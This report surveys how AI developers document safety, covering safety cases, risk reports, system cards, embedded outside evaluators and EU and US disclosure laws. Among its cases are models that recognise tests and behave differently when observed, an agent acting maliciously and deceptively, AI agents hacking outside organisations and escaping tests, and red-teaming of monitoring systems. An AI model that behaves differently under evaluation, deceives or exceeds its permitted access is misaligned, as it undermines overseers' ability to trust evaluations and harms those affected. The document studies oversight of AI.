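Google DeepMind used an inability argument in a safety case it published in 2025 on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. The company argued that its models were not good enough at acting stealthily, or at understanding their own situation, to scheme successfully.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assessed the safety case against the rigour needed for a deployment decision and found "important gaps and shortcomings". The reviewers attributed these more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. They also worried that their criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases. By publishing its reasoning, DeepMind had exposed itself to detailed criticism that a developer publishing nothing would have avoided.

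Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its versions "risk reports". The first, in 2025, dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It showed both the full and the redacted text to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall assessment. Unlike QinetiQ, which failed to read the material it had, METR read the file, but it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and its methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game the review.

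More reports followed in 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) lists several unflattering episodes that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. The August report also covers a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally, so outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of discovering its faults. Anthropic disclosed the kind of fact that Cruise's managers had kept quiet about, although only Anthropic knows whether its list is complete.

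### The Opus 4.6 report against Haddon-Cave's criteria

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report does well on one of Haddon-Cave's main complaints, the presumption of safety, because it is about risk. It is also home-grown, in the sense that the people who built the model and use it every day wrote the report. But Haddon-Cave wanted to take the work away from the manufacturer, and Anthropic is both the manufacturer and one of the operators. Its staff know the system as well as the crews at Kinloss knew the Nimrod, but they also have as much to gain from a good verdict as BAE had, and no public body wrote the case with them.

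Anyone can download the report, so it is more accessible than a file on a single terminal. Anthropic removed some passages that might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse the model. Its technical staff could read the missing text, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers. METR received an unredacted version and commented on the redactions for the public one. This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, because a reader who has seen both versions can object if the company removed something only because it was embarrassing.

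METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved it in places. METR also wrote its own synopsis of the argument, which suggests that outside readers needed a shorter version.

The report does worst on "succinct" and "document-lite", if a reader counts everything needed to follow the argument. METR reviewed the 11 February version, then a revised one it received on 3 March, and explained the differences in an appendix. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the revised version. Anthropic also issued a broader risk report dated February, and METR wrote two versions of its review of one section. In April the company published a separate update on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator who wanted the current position that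 spring had to reconcile at least three company reports and four reviews. The revisions at least show that people were using the documents, whereas Haddon-Cave had complained of safety cases that sat untouched on a shelf. A single document with the changes marked would have shown the same thing and been much easier to follow.

A large effort is proportionate when the possible harm is a catastrophe, so the remaining doubt is about timing. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after it launched the model, and METR published its reviews in March. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned against writing a safety case once the design is final, because by then its writers are under pressure to make the best of the evidence they have. METR's published criticism came too late to affect the launch, though it could improve the report and the next model's safeguards.

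### A place to push, or a longer file

Supporters of safety cases think that an explicit argument helps reviewers find its weak points. The best recent evidence for this is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating AI research was low. METR doubted the survey evidence behind one step, because its own research had shown that people answer similar surveys unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR could find this gap because Anthropic had written down the steps of its reasoning, which a table of test scores would not have shown.

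Critics reply that a company that has to argue for a conclusion will behave like an advocate. BAE's managers wanted a finished safety case, which by definition concludes that the system is safe. Sujan et al. (2016) note that several industries accept safety cases as a way to show disciplined risk management, but cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from a safety engineering perspective at a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, finds significant limitations in how AI researchers have borrowed the method. It proposes better foundations for AI safety cases and works through an example about a model that hides its aims and has dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

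A neat argument can also hide awkward details, a problem Kelly called an "approximation to the truth". Three days after Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview, it amended a passage about red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Someone who read only the first version could have overestimated the monitoring, much as a reader of the Nimrod safety case would have trusted a fire suppression system that did not exist. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it listed the correction at the front of the document.

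The supporters have the stronger argument when a skilled reader has access to the evidence and time to use it. A safety case does not guarantee such a reader, and a polished one may make an unskilled or hurried reader more willing to sign. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to list on the first page every claim that still lacks support and every result that counts against the conclusion. They could also require each reviewer to state which documents they have read. If the first page of the Nimrod safety case had given the share of hazards still open, everyone at the 2004 handover meetings would have known that the case was unfinished, including those who had not read it.

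## System cards of leading AI developers and the evaluators who check them

Unlike a safety case, which argues for one conclusion, the system card that a developer publishes with a new model usually presents test results, known risks and descriptions of safeguards, and readers have to draw their own conclusions. Few people outside the company see a fuller account of the model.

### From a short card to 30,700 words

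In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each machine-learning model come with a model card, a short document in which developers give its intended uses and test results. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 32 hours. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and OpenAI's longest was for its Astra model.

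That average is still well below the 50,000 words of a typical company annual report in 2013, and far below the length of a drug application. But an annual report comes out only once a year and keeps the same main sections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models in a single week around the start of September 2026. Reading four cards of average length would take about eight hours, not including the time needed to compare them.

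System cards have grown longer partly because developers test for more things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and flattery of users, and reported test attacks on the model by several outside organisations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's inner workings and its tendency to cheat on tasks. Most of these tests would have been pointless on a model from 2019. A long card is therefore poor evidence that a developer wants to hide something, and a developer that had tested nothing could publish a very short one.

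### A lower misbehaviour rate, and the figure beside it

In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, published its findings on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved significantly less often than earlier models, but it also wrote much more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. One passage began "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". The increase in such remarks made Apollo less confident in the finding that Argon misbehaved less.

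The second figure can change the meaning of the first completely. Suppose testers run 1,000 tests on each of two models:

| Hypothetical results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with misbehaviour | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Tests the model recognised as tests | 100 | 800 |
| Misbehaviour rate, excluding recognised tests | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The last row assumes that neither model misbehaved when it recognised a test. In that case the new model is no safer than the old one, only better at spotting tests. If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, the first row is the right comparison and the new model misbehaves a quarter as often. To choose between these readings, a reader needs to know in how many of the misbehaving runs the model recognised the test. A card could report the totals for misbehaviour and for recognition, many pages apart,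 and still leave out that number.

Even the count of recognised tests may be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this is "no longer visible" in newer models.

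Argon also scored near the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage research, and did better than the human comparison group. Scores that high cannot show how much more a model could do, so Apollo was less sure of the upper limit on Argon's abilities.

Apollo's summary gives the lower misbehaviour rate and its main qualification in the same sentence. Without the qualification, the summary would report the rate accurately but still mislead readers. Developers sometimes qualify their own results in the same way. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported signs that its models recognise tests and acknowledged that this can weaken confidence in an evaluation.

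### The same test under different settings

Comparing two developers' cards is harder than reading one, because developers often test different things. Among the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 focused on which requests the model refused and how well it resisted attacks, while Meta's card for Llama 4 focused more on the model's environmental footprint and on managing its user community. The documents for the five leading models and 100 ordinary model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used 947 different section names. Information on evaluation appeared under 52 names and information on how to use a model under 97, so searching every file for "intended use" would miss much of what developers had written about it.

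Even when two system cards report the same test, scores that look comparable may not be. Campsie and colleagues note that the scores may come from different versions of the test or only some of its tasks, and that the models may have been allowed different amounts of reasoning or given different tools.

The number of attempts shows how much a setting can matter. In a hypothetical hacking test of 100 tasks, developer A gives its model one attempt at each task, and the model solves 70. Developer B allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works, and its model solves 80. B's model looks more dangerous. But if every attempt at every task has the same chance *p* of success, then

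1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 0.42

and B's model would solve only about 42 tasks with one attempt. At the other extreme, it might solve the same 80 tasks every time and fail the other 20 every time, in which case its score on one attempt would also be 80. Without the result of each attempt, a reader cannot tell which model is the better hacker, even if both developers have described their settings honestly.

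Developers also switch to harder tests once several models score close to 100%, because the remaining differences mean little. That is often a good reason to change a test, but the new scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones. An outside evaluator could solve part of the problem by running the same tests under the same settings on every developer's model, if the developers gave it equal access.

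### Too much material, or too little

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents "has exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing. The length and inconsistency of system cards give some support to this charge of overload. A competing criticism is that the cards leave out what matters, so making them shorter or tidier would not help.

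Mamirov and colleagues collected some evidence for the second charge. They scored the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale, giving safety the most weight. Because information was missing or thin, the models together lost 74% of the points available for deceptive behaviour, 62% for hallucinations (invented facts) and 58% for child-safety tests. Documentation of technical matters was much better. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about a fifth discussed whether anyone could explain its outputs.

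These totals are less informative about the long cards from leading developers, because the 50 models included image models and others for which some safety topics may hardly apply. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. Small differences between companies deserve little weight, because language models did the scoring and the paper reports 23 topics while its scoring table lists 36.

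A high score also means only that a developer had covered a topic. xAI's documentation ranked near the top in 2025, yet Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, a later model, as the first Grok with an extensive model card. Their standards may have differed from the ranking's, or a fairly short document may have touched on most of the required topics. In either case, a reader could learn little from the score about how well xAI had tested its models.

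Developers supplied the data for the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Mamirov and colleagues, whose own project counted only what anyone could find online. The Index's method should give a fuller picture of a company that cooperates, but an outsider may not be able to find the same facts without asking. Both projects measure what developers disclose, and neither can show that a disclosed test result is right.

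A clearer case of omission appears in the public version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

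The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close it was. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report did not include the private estimate. Nothing in Brinsa's account shows that Anthropic chose the wording to mislead.

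For people outside a developer, omission therefore looks like a larger fault than length. If a long card is public, one capable reader who is willing to go through it can explain it to everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does this, often in book-length analyses. Campsie and colleagues call his work unparalleled, but they also take it as a sign of how hard the cards have become to understand. This is a good argument for letting developers publish long cards, but it depends on people like him continuing to do the work, and their analyses help less when an official has to make a decision within days.

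### METR's desks at Anthropic

An evaluator inside the company can read much of what the public card leaves out. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. A month later the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

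Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could read that material and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for evaluators to work inside the company. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using earlier versions internally for months, and a test of the finished model cannot show whether the company's monitoring covered those versions.

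METR had already reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had used such access to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and had discovered several new weaknesses. Someone with only the company's documents could not have tried this.

METR's longest stay at Anthropic so far lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, who interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

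METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, this index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Different ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

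In a notice at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

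This is secrecy rather than omission, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. The Wisconsin court in the COMPAS case was in a similar position, except that nobody had examined the hidden method on its behalf. Readers of METR's report have to trust the people who saw the evidence. They need more trust than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they cannot judge whether METR chose the best one.

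### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a pledge similar to Amodei's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each evaluator has a narrower job at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic.

| | Time and staff | What they can see | Limits on what they publish |
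|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviews | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, and must confirm some of what its staff say |
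| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to look for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo plans to write two reports. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any redaction affects its conclusions.

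Apollo's rule on interviews is more restrictive. It cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. One argument for the rule is that an employee may misremember or exaggerate. But Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, and an engineer who can point to the right log saves an evaluator days of searching. Apollo can publish what the log shows if it finds the log. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined.

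Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit that was due to begin in early December. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. The two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have yet to settle the details.

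The ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models the public knows least about. An unreleased model usually has no system card, and the public report will not mention any serious fault Transluce finds in such a model. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's executives will at least receive them.

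METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run so far that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire, which specialises in studying the inner workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this job looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce's own description supports his argument.

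### Thirteen hundred transcripts in six days

A smaller investigation in August 2026 shows how outsiders cope when a developer does give them a huge record. Three people tried to understand what about 1,200 OpenAI agents had done during a hacking incident the month before. Two were from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was on contract to METR. According to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had limitations.

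According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. If all three had spent eight-hour days only reading, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript.

The investigators therefore had language models do much of the reading. OpenAI covered the cost, which the investigators' full report puts at about $400,000 at customer prices. This made the record manageable, but the summaries were not always reliable. One model's summary of a transcript did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive, and the investigators called the summary substantially misleading. A second model, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.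 The investigators had no specific evidence that either model did this on purpose.

They noticed that error, but may have accepted similar ones elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model they used to read the transcripts, had also produced roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. It would have been safer to have a rival company's model read a sample of the transcripts too, and then a person read those on which the two models disagreed.

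The investigators disclosed several limits on their work. Nearly all of their data covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, although related events began in May and continued after 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of its internal investigation and planned fixes. They could not run new tests on the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not confirm the contents of OpenAI's report because they did not see it before publication.

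OpenAI redacted almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions Greenblatt and his colleagues reached, except where they noted it. The agreement on scope limited their investigation far more than the redactions did. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, a question that investigators weren't allowed to ask is invisible to readers unless the investigators mention it, as Greenblatt and his colleagues did.

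### How independent an embedded evaluator can be

Because readers must take so much on trust, it matters whether evaluators are independent enough to criticize the developer. METR is fairly independent financially. It takes no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for these assessments, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the developer it assesses has a conflict of interest, even if Goodfire refused.

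Friendship may be harder to guard against. Chiodo expects auditors who have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it difficult to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding is likely to lead to "cultural capture", the ordinary regulatory capture that Wagner contrasted with information capture. Embedding reduces the risk of information capture, because evaluators can ask someone which documents matter, but it makes ordinary capture more likely.

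Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, and that METR has too few people for the job.

METR's record is better than this suggests. It publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, told readers that most of the key evidence was missing, and reported new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But none of these findings stopped a launch, and METR did not recommend stopping one in any of these cases. An evaluator can disagree with a developer about a threshold and stay on good terms with it, so nobody will know how independent METR is until it has a finding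 that would block a major Anthropic release.

A longer and more regular arrangement would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising urgent concerns. Evaluators who publish on a fixed schedule do not have to decide whether a finding is bad enough to justify a special report, and readers would notice a missing report. Transluce already has one route for raising urgent concerns, because it can take disputes over access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

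Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The two are more alike in where they work and what records they can see than in their powers. Bank supervisors can demand a document or refuse to approve a risk model even if the bank objects. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could object publicly but could not force the company to restore its access.

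## Laws that require AI documentation

METR reads Anthropic's records by invitation, but a law can require a developer to write documents and hand them over. The European Union, California, New York State and New York City all have such laws. These laws help an overseer only if someone reads the documents and can act on a bad one. The FDA can refuse to file a disorganised drug application and keep the drug off the market in the meantime, but no regulator has a comparable power over most AI systems.

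| Law | What the company writes | For whom | Required form | Who checks it | Can the checker send it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | File on design, data, tests and risks | National authorities, notified bodies | List of topics | A notified body for some systems, otherwise an authority that asks | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | File on training and testing | AI Office, national authorities | List of topics, with an optional form | AI Office, if it asks | Yes, and it can fine |
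| EU AI Act, training-data summary (in force, but from August 2027 for older models) | Summary of training content | The public | Fixed template | AI Office and outside researchers | The AI Office can |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | The public, state emergency office | No template | Emergency office, attorney general | No, but the attorney general can sue |
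| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public, a new state office | No template in the act | The new office, attorney general | No set procedure, but the attorney general can sue |
| California AB 2013 (in force) | Summary of training data | The public | Twelve topics, no template | No agency named | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Results of a yearly bias audit | Job applicants, the public | Set statistics | City consumer department | No, but it can fine |

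### The file on a high-risk system

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if companies or public bodies use it for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or if it is a safety component of certain products. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form".

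Under Annex IV, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to explain what the software is for, how it ranks people, why the designers built it that way and where the training data came from. It would also have to describe how a recruiter can oversee the ranking, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The Act does not set a length or an order for this material, though it provides for a simplified form for small firms. The training chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, written for data-protection officers, says that organisations can present the information in any form, but that making it hard to find in the documentation goes against the spirit of the rules and risks a penalty.

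Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires documentation to be "clear" and "comprehensive", two requirements that can conflict. A provider that gives an authority incomplete information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, so its lawyers will tend to add pages, much as companies did when commenting on US air-pollution rules. A confusing file would also break Article 11, but nobody knows how confusing a file must be to do so, because the duty has not begun. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

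A notified body that has to certify a system can demand more evidence or refuse the certificate, powers similar to the FDA's. But most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, and perhaps nobody outside the company will read their documentation until something goes wrong. An authority that investigates can see the documentation and datasets, and in some cases the source code.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

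General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under Article 53, the developer must keep a technical file and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI requires the file to cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must add their testing methods and results. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

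A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form puts most of the Annex XI information in one place and marks which items the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model may see. The form recommends only a few hundred words for several answers. Developers do not have to send the completed form to anyone until an authority asks for it.

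The code is stricter about systemic risk. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a model report when they release a model, without waiting for a request. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, so it resembles a safety case. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

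Choosing examples at random makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering ones, but five examples will rarely include an uncommon failure. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, five random examples have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including at least one failure. With 300 examples the chance rises to 95%, so the power to request more examples matters much more than the original five.

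Developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The Office can request documents under Article 91, test the model directly or through outside experts under Article 92, and require the developer to reduce a risk under Article 93. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

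### The AI Office's first requests

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent their theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

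In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the document, which is titled "Simple request for information". He thinks it was less simple than the title suggests, and that the AI Office now expects developers to have their paperwork ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it decide what to look for in a developer's file.

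*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the closest an AI regulator has come to returning a company's documentation as inadequate. It is not publicly known whether the documents left something out or were just hard to use.

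The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a product goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that this exemption includes agents that escaped from a test. If they are right, the AI Office could demand a good account of the finished model but not of the failure that prompted its questions.

The AI Office also needs staff to read the documents it receives. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units most involved in enforcement have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. A report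 by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

These numbers don't show whether the office is too small, because much depends on how it divides the work. Still, a small staff has a reason to settle matters in conversation, and the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Within days, a dialogue can bring a confusing document to an engineer who understands it. But outsiders learn little from these dialogues, and regulators who depend on friendly conversations with a company may hesitate to fine it.

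### Safety reports in California and New York

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

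The law expressly lets a developer put this information in a larger document, such as a system card, so that it doesn't have to write the same thing twice. The required summary can therefore be a few paragraphs in a 30,000-word card, and a reader who cannot find them has no way to make the developer move them.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore be more likely to face a penalty for claiming a safeguard it did not have than for describing a real one badly.

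New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers and be responsible for reading their documents.

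### Training data and the three gaps

AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a summary of its training data. The summary must include the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this law and its EU counterpart to describe three ways a disclosure law can fail.

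The specification gap arises when a law requires information that cannot serve the law's purpose. The Commission says the EU summary should help copyright holders exercise their rights. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for its title, but the EU and California laws require only a general description. In California, this was partly the result of lobbying. Shen and colleagues describe how legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers after companies objected that the bill threatened trade secrets.

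The novelist can learn very little from the resulting summaries. OpenAI wrote that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, and information that users and human trainers provide. Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, saying that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave more detail, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three summaries is specific enough to protect anyone's rights. The documents are short and easy to read, so the problem is missing information rather than too much of it, and the law permits most of these omissions.

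A law can require documentation that no one checks. AB 2013, for example, names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably use a general law on unfair competition, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. An honest summary of training data can cost a company much more if it reveals copyright infringement, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Orr (2026) also argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits reward developers for saying little. This gives companies a motive to be vague, but it doesn't prove why any particular company was.

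An agency alone would not close the gap. Shen and colleagues point out that the FDA tested a random sample of foods in 1994, found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content, and later gave up random sampling. AI documentation is harder to check than a food label, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a food, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model everything that went into its training.

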